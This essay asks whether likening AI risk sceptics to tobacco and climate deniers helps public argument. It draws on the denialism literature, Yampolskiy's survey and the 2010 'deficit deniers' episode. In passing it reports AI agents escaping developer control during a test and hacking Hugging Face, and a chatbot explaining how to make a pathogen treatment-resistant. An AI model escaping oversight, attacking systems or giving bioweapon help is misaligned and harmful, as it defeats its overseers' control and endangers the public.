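# Calling AI Risk Sceptics Deniers: When the Comparison with Tobacco and Climate Denial Helps or Harms Public Argument

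## The dispute over AI risk and the charge of denial

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction. Computer scientists have argued for decades over whether it deserves serious worry, and by 2026 the argument had reached the US Congress. Some people who warn about AI call those who reject the warnings "deniers". The word recalls the tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe and the oil companies that disputed that burning fossil fuels was changing the climate.

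David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in September in the American left-wing magazine *The Nation*, directs the charge at progressive critics of AI. Futrelle expected them to amplify bad news about the industry, but found that a "surprisingly large subset" dismissed such news as marketing by companies that want their products to look powerful.

He bases this on the events of that summer. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step) escaped OpenAI's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, supported Coxon and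 put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Futrelle asks how a man who denounced his employer as he resigned could be advertising for it. He is imprecise on one detail, saying that some 1,200 agents coordinated the attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 took part.

Futrelle does not call everyone who doubts an AI takeover a denier. He credits observers who thought a takeover unlikely but recognised that a malicious person could use a similar swarm of agents to attack government websites or the controls of a water plant. He objects to people who dismissed the reports.

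Two days later, Richard Seymour set out much the view that Futrelle attacks, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour argues that when insiders say their products could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves investment to match. He adds that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Critics on the left call such warnings "criti-hype", meaning alarm that flatters the companies under criticism. Leigh Phillips took the other side, also in *Jacobin*, with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). People on the left therefore disagree about AI risk, sometimes within the same magazine. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* lists *The Nation* itself among the places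 that had echoed the view of chatbots as mere autocomplete.

### Five claims that come apart

Most accounts of how AI could do damage on that scale involve either loss of control or misuse. In the loss-of-control account, developers build systems that can do the work of AI researchers, those systems help to build better ones, and people eventually cannot stop a system that is more capable than they are and pursues aims nobody chose. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a forecast by the AI Futures Project that a system able to match the staff of an AI laboratory will arrive in 2027. In the misuse account, a person does harm using skill that AI supplies. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman describes a Stanford biosecurity expert whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot. The chatbot explained how to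 make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it.

Several separate claims are in play here:

1. AI is highly capable and improving.
2. AI systems have already acted against their developers' intentions.
3. Future systems could cause catastrophe.
4. The chance of that is high.
5. A given law or pause is needed.

People may accept some of these claims and reject others. On capability, Bregman cites METR, a research group that measures the length of programming tasks an AI system can complete alone by how long they would take a skilled human. The figure was about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), thinks capability is overstated and worries about narrower harms because overselling has put unready systems into war and health care. By contrast, the entrepreneur Stephen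 Messer, in *The death of humanity* (2026), expects AI to bring "the most magical age in human history" and says the death of humanity is not coming.

Some people who reject the alarm over AI accept the claim that AI systems have already defied their developers. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* (2026) agrees that the agents in the Hugging Face incident "went rogue" but argues that hacking a website is very different from hacking critical infrastructure. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves the question of extinction open but treats other catastrophic harms as a clear risk.

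Estimates of the risk differ in size and in what they measure. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) of about a 50% chance that "we all die". Hubinger's figure is above 10% within a decade. Wennerberg quotes another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, as saying maybe 20% within one year, but for a wider class of outcomes that includes major wars and the release of bioweapons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and presumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will come eventually. He rejects the claim that AI will cause extinction by 2030 because he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to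 kill everyone.

People who agree on nearly everything else disagree about policy. Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI research until the US has a strict safety regime. Bregman thinks that ignoring AI could be more disastrous than ignoring the climate, but he rejects a moratorium. He says that if data centres are stopped in California, companies will build them in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

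Even a flat dismissal of AI risk can be ambiguous. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that colleagues who dismiss the risk rarely make clear whether they think the chance is negligible or real but not worth acting on. Evidence could settle how large the chance is, but would not by itself settle how much caution it deserves.

### Denying what AI can do and denying that it is dangerous

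Some writers who complain of "AI denialism" mean a refusal to admit what AI can do. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs Unanimous AI, used the word that way in *The rise of AI denialism* (2025), an essay for Big Think, and made the same case in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. He objects to people who say that progress has stalled, that AI output is "slop" and that the investment is a bubble. He explains their view as denial, the first stage of grief: people cannot face losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines, so they embrace a story in which the machines are failing. Benjamin Bratton had earlier sorted reactions to AI by the stages of grief, starting with "AI Denial", in Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*. Rosenberg has also warned about superintelligence for over a decade, and he thinks that denying AI's capability leaves people less prepared for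 its risks.

Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* that Rosenberg names no one who holds these views. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the VentureBeat essay, which identifies its opponents only as "pundits and influencers". Stevens also points out that Rosenberg slides between denialism, the rejection of established facts, and denial, a psychological reaction to bad news, which makes critics seem to have a psychological problem. Stevens would keep "denialism" for statements such as "AI doesn't exist" or "AI systems never improve". Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design and has its own commitments about human uniqueness, but that does not weaken the objection that Rosenberg names no one.

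Other writers name the people they accuse of denial. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk singles out a *New Yorker* essay in which Jia Tolentino called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT. Mounk distinguishes three forms of denialism: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot" stringing together likely words, and that it will not much affect the economy. He calls the first plainly wrong, and people can check whether it is. The economic forecast is harder to check, and Mounk grants that distinguished economists share it.

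The parrot image comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of current or near-future technologies. Her claim, though it sounds like Stevens's "AI doesn't exist", is about whether the term names one thing, so listing what chatbots can do does not refute it.

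Bregman combines the complaint that sceptics deny AI's capabilities with the complaint that they deny its dangers. He names Noam Chomsky, Bender and Gebru, and compares the sceptics' retreat to that of climate deniers, who said first that the climate was not warming, then that humans were not the cause, then that it would not be so bad. He says AI sceptics went from "stochastic parrot" to "it'll never reason", then to "no serious business is using it" and then to "bubble". These AI claims are all about capability or money, not danger. Later he also applies the phrase "climate denial" to people who would respond to AI by shouting no and abandoning the field. By that usage, someone who wants to halt AI because they think it is capable, already disobedient and likely to cause catastrophe could still count as a denier.

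### Yampolskiy's survey

The use of "denial" to mean denying AI's dangers has an academic source in the work of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He dates his first use of "AI risk denier" to a 2015 paper and developed the idea in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He adapted his definition from the language of climate change denial, citing Wikipedia's article on it. Under this definition, people deny AI risk when, contrary to what scientists agree on, they reject it, dismiss it or raise "unwarranted doubt" about it. He calls denying risk from existing systems "pure denialism", but he calls doubt about future superintelligent systems scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that do not yet exist.

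The definition depends on a consensus, but Yampolskiy is inconsistent about whose consensus it is. He finds it in the AI safety community "and beyond it", citing open letters with thousands of signatures. Yet he also says that AI safety grew up outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. When opponents appeal to that majority, he answers that nobody gets to vote on reality. That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that makes someone a denier for contradicting a consensus.

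Yampolskiy's main parallel with tobacco and oil is conflict of interest. Tobacco representatives vouched for cigarettes, oil companies rejected worries about the climate "despite knowing better", and AI researchers and executives have salaries, stock options and reputations that depend on unobstructed development. He also argues that warming by a few degrees over a century leaves time to respond, whereas a sudden leap to superintelligence would be like warming by 100 degrees in a week. His other parallels have less support. He says that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk, but cites only a single archived web page.

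He sorts the sceptics' objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous points. They include "too far" in the future, "we can always just turn it off" and "let the smarter beings win". Some of the people he counts as sceptics accept the danger. Those who make the last objection agree that superintelligence would endanger humanity but do not mind, and others hold that AI can never be safe.

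Yampolskiy argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, and he places most of his hope in education. He thinks intelligent people who read the best work on AI risk will find it hard to remain unconvinced. From the risk researcher Seth Baum's 2018 papers he borrows measures against misinformation, including damaging the reputations of those who spread it, building expert consensus and warning people of false claims before they meet them. He wants people to call out denialism explicitly and safety researchers to be "non-compromising", but he also passes on advice to avoid polarizing associations and overly vivid disaster scenarios, and he does not explain how to do all of this at once. He acknowledges that safety researchers have biases too, including himself, since he would benefit if his field flourished, and he suggests that juries of scientists from outside the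 field judge particular claims.

A sequel, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), draws the line between denialism and scepticism differently. It defines denialism as dismissing the idea that the dangers exist at all, and scepticism as accepting some danger while doubting its extent. These definitions do not mention consensus or the difference between present and future systems. The paper also classifies the sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presupposes that each argument is an error.

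### "Doomer" and "alarmist"

Sceptics also have labels for people who warn about AI risk. Yampolskiy collects dozens of insults, including "alarmism", "luddite", "technopanic" and "fearmongers". He also cites a January 2016 announcement in which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "Artificial Intelligence Alarmists". In this usage, an alarmist is someone who exaggerates a danger. "Doomer", the more common taunt in the 2026 quarrel, means someone who expects AI to end in disaster.

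Marcus calls Coxon a "card-carrying member" of the Doomer party and argues that a decade of such talk has made the AI companies richer, because investors take warnings that AI is deadly as a sign that it is powerful. From the left, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, describe Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI as part of his "descent into doomerism". "Doomer" is as loose a term as "denier", since it can cover both Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, and Sanders, who wants to outlaw what Anthropic is trying to build. But using a rude name need not mean refusing to listen. Wennerberg writes of "prophets of doom" and presumes throughout that they are sincere and that industry has not compromised them.

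### The argument for the label

The case for calling someone an AI risk denier has three premises, though few writers who use the word state them all:

1. Some claim about the danger of AI is well enough established that rejecting it is an error.
2. Those who reject it use the tactics, or serve the interests, known from tobacco and oil.
3. Saying so leaves the public better informed.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) boldly states the premise about established danger. After three incidents with AI agents in three weeks, the writer declared that rogue AI was "no longer hypothetical" and that the debate over AIs turning against humans could "be laid to rest". For the premise about tactics and interests, Yampolskiy draws the comparison with tobacco executives, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, contends that industry insiders and political groups are promoting online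 attacks on people who warn about AI. Writers usually don't argue for the premise about the public. Yampolskiy says that calling out AI risk denialism is as necessary as fighting denialism about history, health care or biology, but he doesn't argue the point.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises concern the same claim and the same people. Proof that agents broke out of a test would not show that Marcus is a denier, because he disputes a different claim, that of extinction by 2030. Evidence that investors fund attacks on safety researchers would not justify applying the label to a progressive critic with no stake in any AI company, unless that critic also used the tactics of denial. The premise about the public concerns how listeners respond, and even an accurate label could teach them nothing or put them off.

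## What denialism is and how it differs from scepticism

Anyone who says that AI sceptics argue like tobacco companies needs an account of how tobacco companies argued. Most writers use the one in *What is Denialism?* (2007), by the American brothers Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, a physiologist and a lawyer. Mark introduced the account on their blog, in posts that another site later collected as *The Problem of Science Denialists* (2012). He defines denialism as "the employment of rhetorical tactics to give the appearance of argument or legitimate debate" where none really exists. People use these tactics, he writes, when they have few or no facts to set against a scientific consensus or overwhelming evidence.

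Like Stevens, he distinguishes denialism from the psychological reaction of denial. He also says that believing a denialist's argument does not make someone a denialist, because such arguments can sound sensible to people who don't know the subject. Someone who repeats online that talk of extinction is marketing may simply have read it in a magazine they trust.

Pascal Diethelm, who campaigns against smoking in Switzerland, and Martin McKee, a professor of public health in London, brought the idea into academic work in *Denialism* (2009). They kept the brothers' definition and added that denialists aim to reject a proposition on which scientists have reached a consensus. They cite Wikipedia for this addition, as Yampolskiy later did for AI risk denial. They also require that people use the tactics "in a concerted way", so one careless post should not make its author a denialist.

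Scepticism is doubt that would yield to sufficient evidence. *How the growth of denialism undermines public health* (McKee and Diethelm, 2010) describes denialists as people who never admit they are wrong, however much contrary evidence they meet. A sceptic and a denialist may therefore say the same thing and differ only in how they respond to new evidence. Sceptics are also better than other people at telling true assertions from false ones, according to evidence cited by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues in an article carried by Pocketmags.

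### The six features

Conspiracy claims come first on the Hoofnagles' list. When nearly all the scientists in a field agree, a denialist attributes this to secret collusion and says peer review is used to silence dissent. Diethelm and McKee accept that conspiracies happen but find it incredible that one could involve an entire scientific community. Mark Hoofnagle argues that leading journals want papers that challenge accepted views, so a researcher with good evidence against the consensus would gain by publishing it. Tobacco companies went further and accused their critics of what the companies themselves were doing. An internal Philip Morris report of 1983 described research on smoking as the work of an "anti-smoking industry", a cartel that manufactured evidence.

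Some AI critics sound as if they are alleging a conspiracy. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats warnings of extinction as a corporate tactic. But the article is about executives with an obvious interest in how the public sees their products, and companies do plan their publicity. The argument would become a conspiracy claim if it had to cover every academic who gives the same warning and has nothing to sell.

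Fake experts are people who present themselves as authorities on a subject while holding views at odds with what is known about it. John Cook, in Skeptical Science's *The 5 characteristics of scientific denialism* (2010), gives the example of long lists of scientists who reject man-made warming, very few of whom have qualifications in climate science. Denialists who use fake experts often attack real ones too. A pro-smoking website described Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine who exposed the tobacco industry's methods, as one of the boldest liars in tobacco control.

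In the AI debate, Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* criticises the film for presenting Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, as standing between two camps. It points out that his Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who worry about extinction. This is an attack on Harris's standing, but the grant is real and a viewer would want to know about it. People who warn about AI have recruited voices too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship for social media creators, including one from TikTok's book-reviewing community, which required 60% of their content during the fellowship to deal with AI's effects on society. These creators would be fake experts only if they claimed to have expertise they lacked.

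Selective citation means citing isolated papers that contradict the consensus, or picking out the weakest papers that support it. Cook's example is a paper which found that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 0.5°C. People who cited it ignored studies that used independent methods and different periods and found about 3°C. A possible AI case is an essay at Schneier on Security (2023), the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog. It reassures readers that the dangers will not be sudden because the roboticist Rodney Brooks "has pointed out" as much, wording that presents one man's forecast as a finding. However, no body of measurements contradicts Brooks's forecast in the way that the other studies contradicted the climate paper.

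The best example of impossible expectations is the set of rules for "Good Epidemiological Practice" that Philip Morris promoted in the early 1990s. Under these rules, an odds ratio of 2 or less would not count as strong evidence of cause. An odds ratio compares the odds of a disease among people exposed to something with the odds among people who were not, so 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds double. Many real hazards raise the odds by less than that. A substance that raised them by half would pass as harmless, however many people it made ill and however many good studies agreed. No body of epidemiologists would adopt the rule, but British American Tobacco was still using it in 2008 to dispute the risk of passive smoking.

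Marcus complains that nobody has properly explained how AI would kill everyone. This seems a fair request because someone could supply such an explanation, whereas Philip Morris proposed a threshold that would have excluded existing research. Marcus would be setting an impossible standard if he rejected every explanation for lacking details that only the event itself could provide. So would anyone who asked for a demonstration of human extinction before taking precautions against it.

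Misrepresentation covers straw men, red herrings and other fallacies. The sociologist Keith Kahn-Harris, writing in Eurozine, gives the example of the claim that AIDS does not exist because researchers have failed to develop a vaccine against it. Cook's climate example is the argument that the climate must be changing naturally now because it changed naturally in the past. By that logic, he says, no arsonist could have started a bushfire, since lightning has started some. In the AI debate, *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, calls fear of AI "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line" and cites climate disasters that did not happen by their predicted dates. Missed forecasts about Arctic ice may be a reason to distrust the people who made them, but they are not evidence about what AI agents can do. The same caution applies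 to comparing AI sceptics with climate deniers, which is also an argument from analogy.

In 2010 McKee and Diethelm added the manufacture of doubt, by which they mean treating any scientific disagreement, real or imagined, as proof that a whole subject is controversial. AlgorithmWatch traces this tactic to a December 1953 meeting of American cigarette executives, who chose to call for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. It sees a similar tactic in a recent lawsuit over addictive design, in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak. That case concerns a narrower harm than AI risk, though. On extinction, AlgorithmWatch thinks AI executives have reversed the tobacco strategy by talking up the danger. And when researchers really are divided, a person who reports the division is not manufacturing doubt.

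*What Is Denialism?* (2024), a review from Leipzig University, examined 50 publications and found broad agreement on the six features but no agreed definition. It proposes that denialism combines the rhetorical tactics with a systematic approach and an underlying motive. Some of the publications add other tactics, including attacks on scientists' personal motives. Such attacks would include Seymour's claim that insiders warn of extinction to attract investment, and Yampolskiy's claim that salaries and stock options explain the views of sceptical AI researchers.

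### The link to Holocaust denial

In his posts, Mark Hoofnagle calls denialists "cranks" and says it is futile to argue with them. In one, he says that many are morally bankrupt. This makes it hard to accept his claim that calling something denialism is not name-calling.

The word "denier" is also associated with Holocaust denial. The Hoofnagles list Holocaust denial among their standard examples of denialism, beside creationism and the rejection of climate science, and Diethelm and McKee mention the parallel when they introduce the term. Holocaust deniers dispute one of the best-documented crimes in history, and the Leipzig review links their denial to the aim of cleaning up the Nazis' reputation. Calling someone a denier therefore suggests bad character as well as error. Diethelm and McKee recognise the problem when opponents make such associations, and list the smokers' lobby's word "nico-nazis",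 for people who want tobacco control, as an example of a fallacy.

Stanley Cohen, a sociologist who studied denial, told Kahn-Harris that he had serious qualms about grouping climate change with the Holocaust. He said the Holocaust is an established historical fact, while global warming is "a debate about possible future outcomes". This contrast is too simple for climate change, because past warming and its human cause are matters of measurement. It suits AI better, since the Hugging Face break-in is a recorded past event and human extinction is a possible future one. Kahn-Harris shares some of Cohen's worry but thinks people still need a word for ideological attacks on well-established findings, which is a good reason to reserve the word for those attacks.

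### Cohen's three kinds of denial

Cohen's *States of Denial* (2001) had earlier set out a more careful vocabulary for how people respond to news of atrocities. It distinguishes three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say that the event did not happen. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but give them another meaning, as when officials call torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, they accept both the facts and their usual meaning but not what follows from them. Cohen's example is a passenger who sees a mugging on the underground, understands what is happening and decides that it is somebody else's business.

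Bregman describes climate deniers retreating from literal denial to interpretive denial and finally to implicatory denial. At that last stage, they concede that the warming is pretty bad but say that China is to blame and that fixing it costs too much.

Each kind has an AI version:

- **Literal:** someone says that OpenAI's agents never broke into Hugging Face and that the company invented the story for publicity.
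- **Interpretive:** The Daily Wire accepts that the agents broke loose but places the hacking of a website in a less alarming class of event.
- **Implicatory:** the people in Yampolskiy's survey who say "let the smarter beings win" accept the danger and see no reason to prevent it.

People who warn about AI risk may also engage in implicatory denial. Schneier on Security observes that many researchers who worry about extinction are developing AI at full speed, and takes this as evidence that a pause is unrealistic. A less charitable reader could see it as people failing to act on what they know.

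Cohen says that denials of all three kinds may be true, or at least sincere. The Daily Wire, for example, is right that a website is not a power grid. He also says that a bystander who stays out of a mugging may be showing good sense. Cohen's categories help identify which claim a person rejects, but leave open whether the person is mistaken.

Cohen also describes what he calls the denial paradox. Calling "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the speaker did know. Strictly, he writes, this is the only legitimate use of the term. By that standard, Yampolskiy makes a proper charge of denial when he says that oil companies rejected worries about the climate "despite knowing better", and internal documents could prove it. To make the same charge against Marcus, an accuser would have to show that Marcus privately expects AI to cause extinction by 2030.

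### When the question is still open

The Hoofnagles' definition does not depend on what people privately know. It applies only when a question is settled, and the six features cannot show whether it is, because people use fallacies and selective quotation to defend true claims, false claims and claims that nobody can yet judge. An essay with all six features is badly argued, but it is denialism only if it also disputes something that other evidence has settled.

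That evidence exists for some claims about AI. Investigators have documented the Hugging Face attack in detail, and anyone who uses the six tactics to cast doubt on it fits the definition. On extinction, however, The Philadelphia Inquirer says that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. If that is the consensus, a campaigner who used selective citation and fake experts to argue that extinction was imminent would be the denialist. But an expert can reject the claim that the danger is imminent and still think it serious.

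Sincere people also often cite evidence selectively, since most of us remember the studies that agreed with us. Kahn-Harris criticises the journalist Michael Specter for extending "denialism" to campaigners against genetically modified food and enthusiasts for alternative medicine, many of whom started from reasonable concerns. He thinks that even Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who rejected the evidence that HIV causes AIDS, arguably began with legitimate reservations about drug companies. A sceptic can become a denialist by holding the same opinion long after others have answered the reservations behind it, as Mbeki did. Cook cites an estimate that the resulting policies caused more than 330,000 deaths.

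Several writers who use the concept of denialism accept that some dissent falls outside it. Cook says that not every argument against global warming uses denialist tactics, and that attacking people's motives is usually counterproductive. *The Subterranean War on Science*, from the Association for Psychological Science, says that publishing dissent in the peer-reviewed literature is not denial. However, much of the AI debate takes place in magazines, podcasts and newsletters, where sceptics can't point to peer review in defence of their arguments.

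### The "deficit deniers"

British politics in 2010 provides a clear example of the label being misused. The new coalition government planned to tighten the public finances by £113 billion before 2015 to reduce a budget deficit of about 11% of national income, the largest in the G20. In August the chancellor, George Osborne, defended the plan in his *Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer* at Bloomberg in London. He said that some opponents denied that any action was necessary, while others accepted cuts in principle but opposed each one in practice. He called both groups "deficit deniers" who were "placing themselves outside of the domestic and international debate".

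But economists were still debating the policy. One of twenty who had signed a February letter supporting early deficit reduction recalled on an LSE blog that many distinguished colleagues thought it risky and wanted to restore growth first. The day after Osborne's speech, Prosser (2010), in *'Deficit deniers' are not the problem*, called the phrase "particularly unfortunate given its connotations". He pointed out that nobody thought Britain could ignore the deficit, and that the argument was over how far to cut and how soon. In Cohen's terms, the critics accepted the fact and disputed what followed from it. McKee and Diethelm, who had done as much as anyone to make the word respectable, objected in their 2010 paper to its use against eminent economists.

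In July, Hasan (2010) had already written, in *I'm proud to be a "deficit denier"*, that after a year of mocking climate sceptics as "deniers" he was amused to find himself on the prime minister's list. He did not deny that the deficit existed. Ten days after Osborne's speech, the Labour politician Ed Balls replied from the same platform with *The growth deniers*, a title that turned the word against Osborne. Balls cited economists who opposed rapid cuts, among them Paul Krugman and David Blanchflower, and argued that the consensus had often been wrong. His examples were Britain's return to the gold standard in 1925, the spending cuts of 1931 and its entry into the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1990.

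Balls's history is itself selective. He looked only at decisions he regarded as major misjudgements, so he found the consensus mistaken each time. He also counted the 1981 budget, which 364 economists protested against, as one of the failures. Prosser, who agreed with him about the danger of the cuts, remembered 1981 as the year when the economy recovered, contrary to the economists' predictions. Balls therefore showed one of the six features while making a serious case that well-known economists shared.

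The disagreement over a pause in AI research is similar. Bregman takes the danger seriously but opposes a moratorium. As Osborne uses the word, a supporter of a moratorium could call him a denier just for opposing it.

### Is the concept testable?

The fullest attack on the concept is Andy West's *The Denialism Frame*, a guest post on the blog of the climate scientist Judith Curry. West is not neutral, since people with views like his are often called deniers. He writes that for the climate "neither calamity or net benefit is ruled out", and he suspects that a social consensus can pass for a scientific one. His argument still deserves an answer, particularly because it does not depend on his being right about the climate.

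West says that Diethelm and McKee offer no objective method for applying their list. In any long public quarrel both sides produce conspiracy theories and fallacies, because even the side with the evidence attracts allies who argue badly. To spot cherry-picking or a false expert, one has to know the field well, and the people who know a disputed field best also tend to be the most polarized. So observers can use the test only if they already know which side is right, which is what the test was meant to reveal. He also doesn't think a fixed standard of proof would help. The case for evolution is overwhelming now, but he asks how it looked to educated people ten years after Darwin published.

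An outsider can check for signs of some denialist tactics without deciding the main question. Diethelm and McKee cite a 2003 paper which concluded that second-hand smoke does not raise the risk of lung cancer or heart disease, and whose authors failed to report competing interests. Confirming that failure requires no knowledge of epidemiology. An outsider can also check whether a quotation is accurate, whether an author has withdrawn a finding, or whether a company proposed its standard of proof only after losing under the old one. Even if both sides have used fallacies, one may have used them more than the other, and the evidence may be stronger on one side.

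West concedes that HIV is a definitive case and that evolution is a very safe bet, so the concept of denialism applies in at least some cases. His point about Darwin is harder to answer. In a young field, the label could be applied to people whose doubts are reasonable at the time. The study of AI extinction risk is such a field, and it concerns systems that do not yet exist.

West also objects that the theory does not properly explain what causes denialism. Diethelm and McKee devote a paragraph to greed, ideology or faith, and eccentricity, while Mark Hoofnagle attributes much of it to dishonesty. West replies that dishonesty cannot explain why 45% of Americans in 2004 believed that God created humans within the past 10,000 years, a figure Diethelm and McKee themselves give. Most of those people were surely sincere. Hoofnagle had allowed for this by distinguishing denialists from the people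 they persuade, but an observer must still work out which of the two is speaking.

*In the 'Twilight Zone'* (2025) argues that sceptics of science often use the ordinary forms of scientific criticism, which makes it hard to tell whether they do so in good or bad faith. Diethelm and McKee list features of denialism, but they do not say how many are enough to identify it, or how often their list would wrongly include a sincere person. A postscript to the Hoofnagles' essay describes how scientists have since adopted and tested the framework, and how others have used it to counter propaganda about vaccines and global warming. But teaching people to recognise a fallacy does not show them who is committing it on purpose.

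A checklist of denialist features can classify most critics correctly and still be wrong about half of those it flags. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 people publicly criticise warnings about AI and that 20 of them act in bad faith. If the checklist flags 80% of those 20 and 20% of the 80 sincere critics, it flags 16 people correctly and 16 by mistake, although it classifies 80 of the 100 correctly.

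The result depends heavily on how common bad faith is to begin with. With the same invented error rates:

| Critics in bad faith, out of 100 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Sincere people among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 83% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

An accuser who has just read about a covert lobbying campaign may assume the bottom row applies when the top row is closer to the truth. In the middle case, where 20 critics argue in bad faith, the checklist would have to wrongly flag no more than about 2% of sincere critics, rather than 20%, for nine out of ten accusations to be correct.

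## How tobacco and oil companies manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone produces or exaggerates on purpose, usually to delay regulation. The tobacco case is clear because company staff wrote down what they were doing, and a federal court later reviewed the documents. The evidence against oil companies also comes partly from their own files, but there is less of it.

### The cigarette makers' "open question"

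Researchers had been linking cigarettes with lung cancer since at least 1939, the date of the first paper mentioned in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. The D.C. Circuit's 2009 appeals ruling, *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al*, names the presidents of five companies: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco. They agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as less risky than their rivals', and jointly hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

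John Hill, who founded the tobacco industry's public relations firm, had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. According to the historian Allan Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill's team considered attacking researchers personally or simply declaring cigarettes safe, but thought both approaches short-sighted. Hill also distrusted advertising, because the public knows that an advertiser has something to sell. Scientists had a reputation for being disinterested, so Hill wanted the industry to take control of the science. His staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had another theory of what caused cancer.

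Some of the doubt that the companies spread therefore began as good-faith dissent. The companies chose it because it was useful to them and brought it to a wider audience.

Although Hill distrusted advertising, the campaign opened with a full-page advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). The companies ran it on 4 January 1954 in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated readership of 43 million. They told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on one, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They said they believed their products were not harmful, and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and a board with no stake in the industry.

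Parts of this were defensible when the companies published it. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) dates the scientific consensus that smoking causes disease to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. She wrote in a heading that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 "although no consensus had yet been reached". Diethelm and McKee's definition of denialism requires a consensus, so the companies did not meet it in 1954. But people can manufacture doubt about a question that is still open if they know more than they admit, and Kessler also found that the companies privately recognised the evidence during those years while jointly denying it in public.

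The promised research body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, was not independent. Hill & Knowlton ran it from offices in the Empire State Building, one floor below the firm's own, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Industry lawyers helped select research projects, a practice that *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined using leaked papers. Some of the money went to "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. Hill & Knowlton also published a newsletter, and *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes one of its headlines, "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". The story may well have been true, but it was no evidence against the link between smoking and lung cancer, since no one claimed that smoking was the only cause.

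Three later memos show how people inside the industry described their position:

- **1963:** Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, assessed the damage that the coming Surgeon General's report might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the document as evidence that top executives already knew smoking was dangerous.
- **1969:** someone at Brown & Williamson proposed adding defensive text to cigarette advertisements and wrote, "Doubt is our product".
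- **1972:** Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, told its president that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on a "holding strategy". As SourceWatch quotes him, this included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

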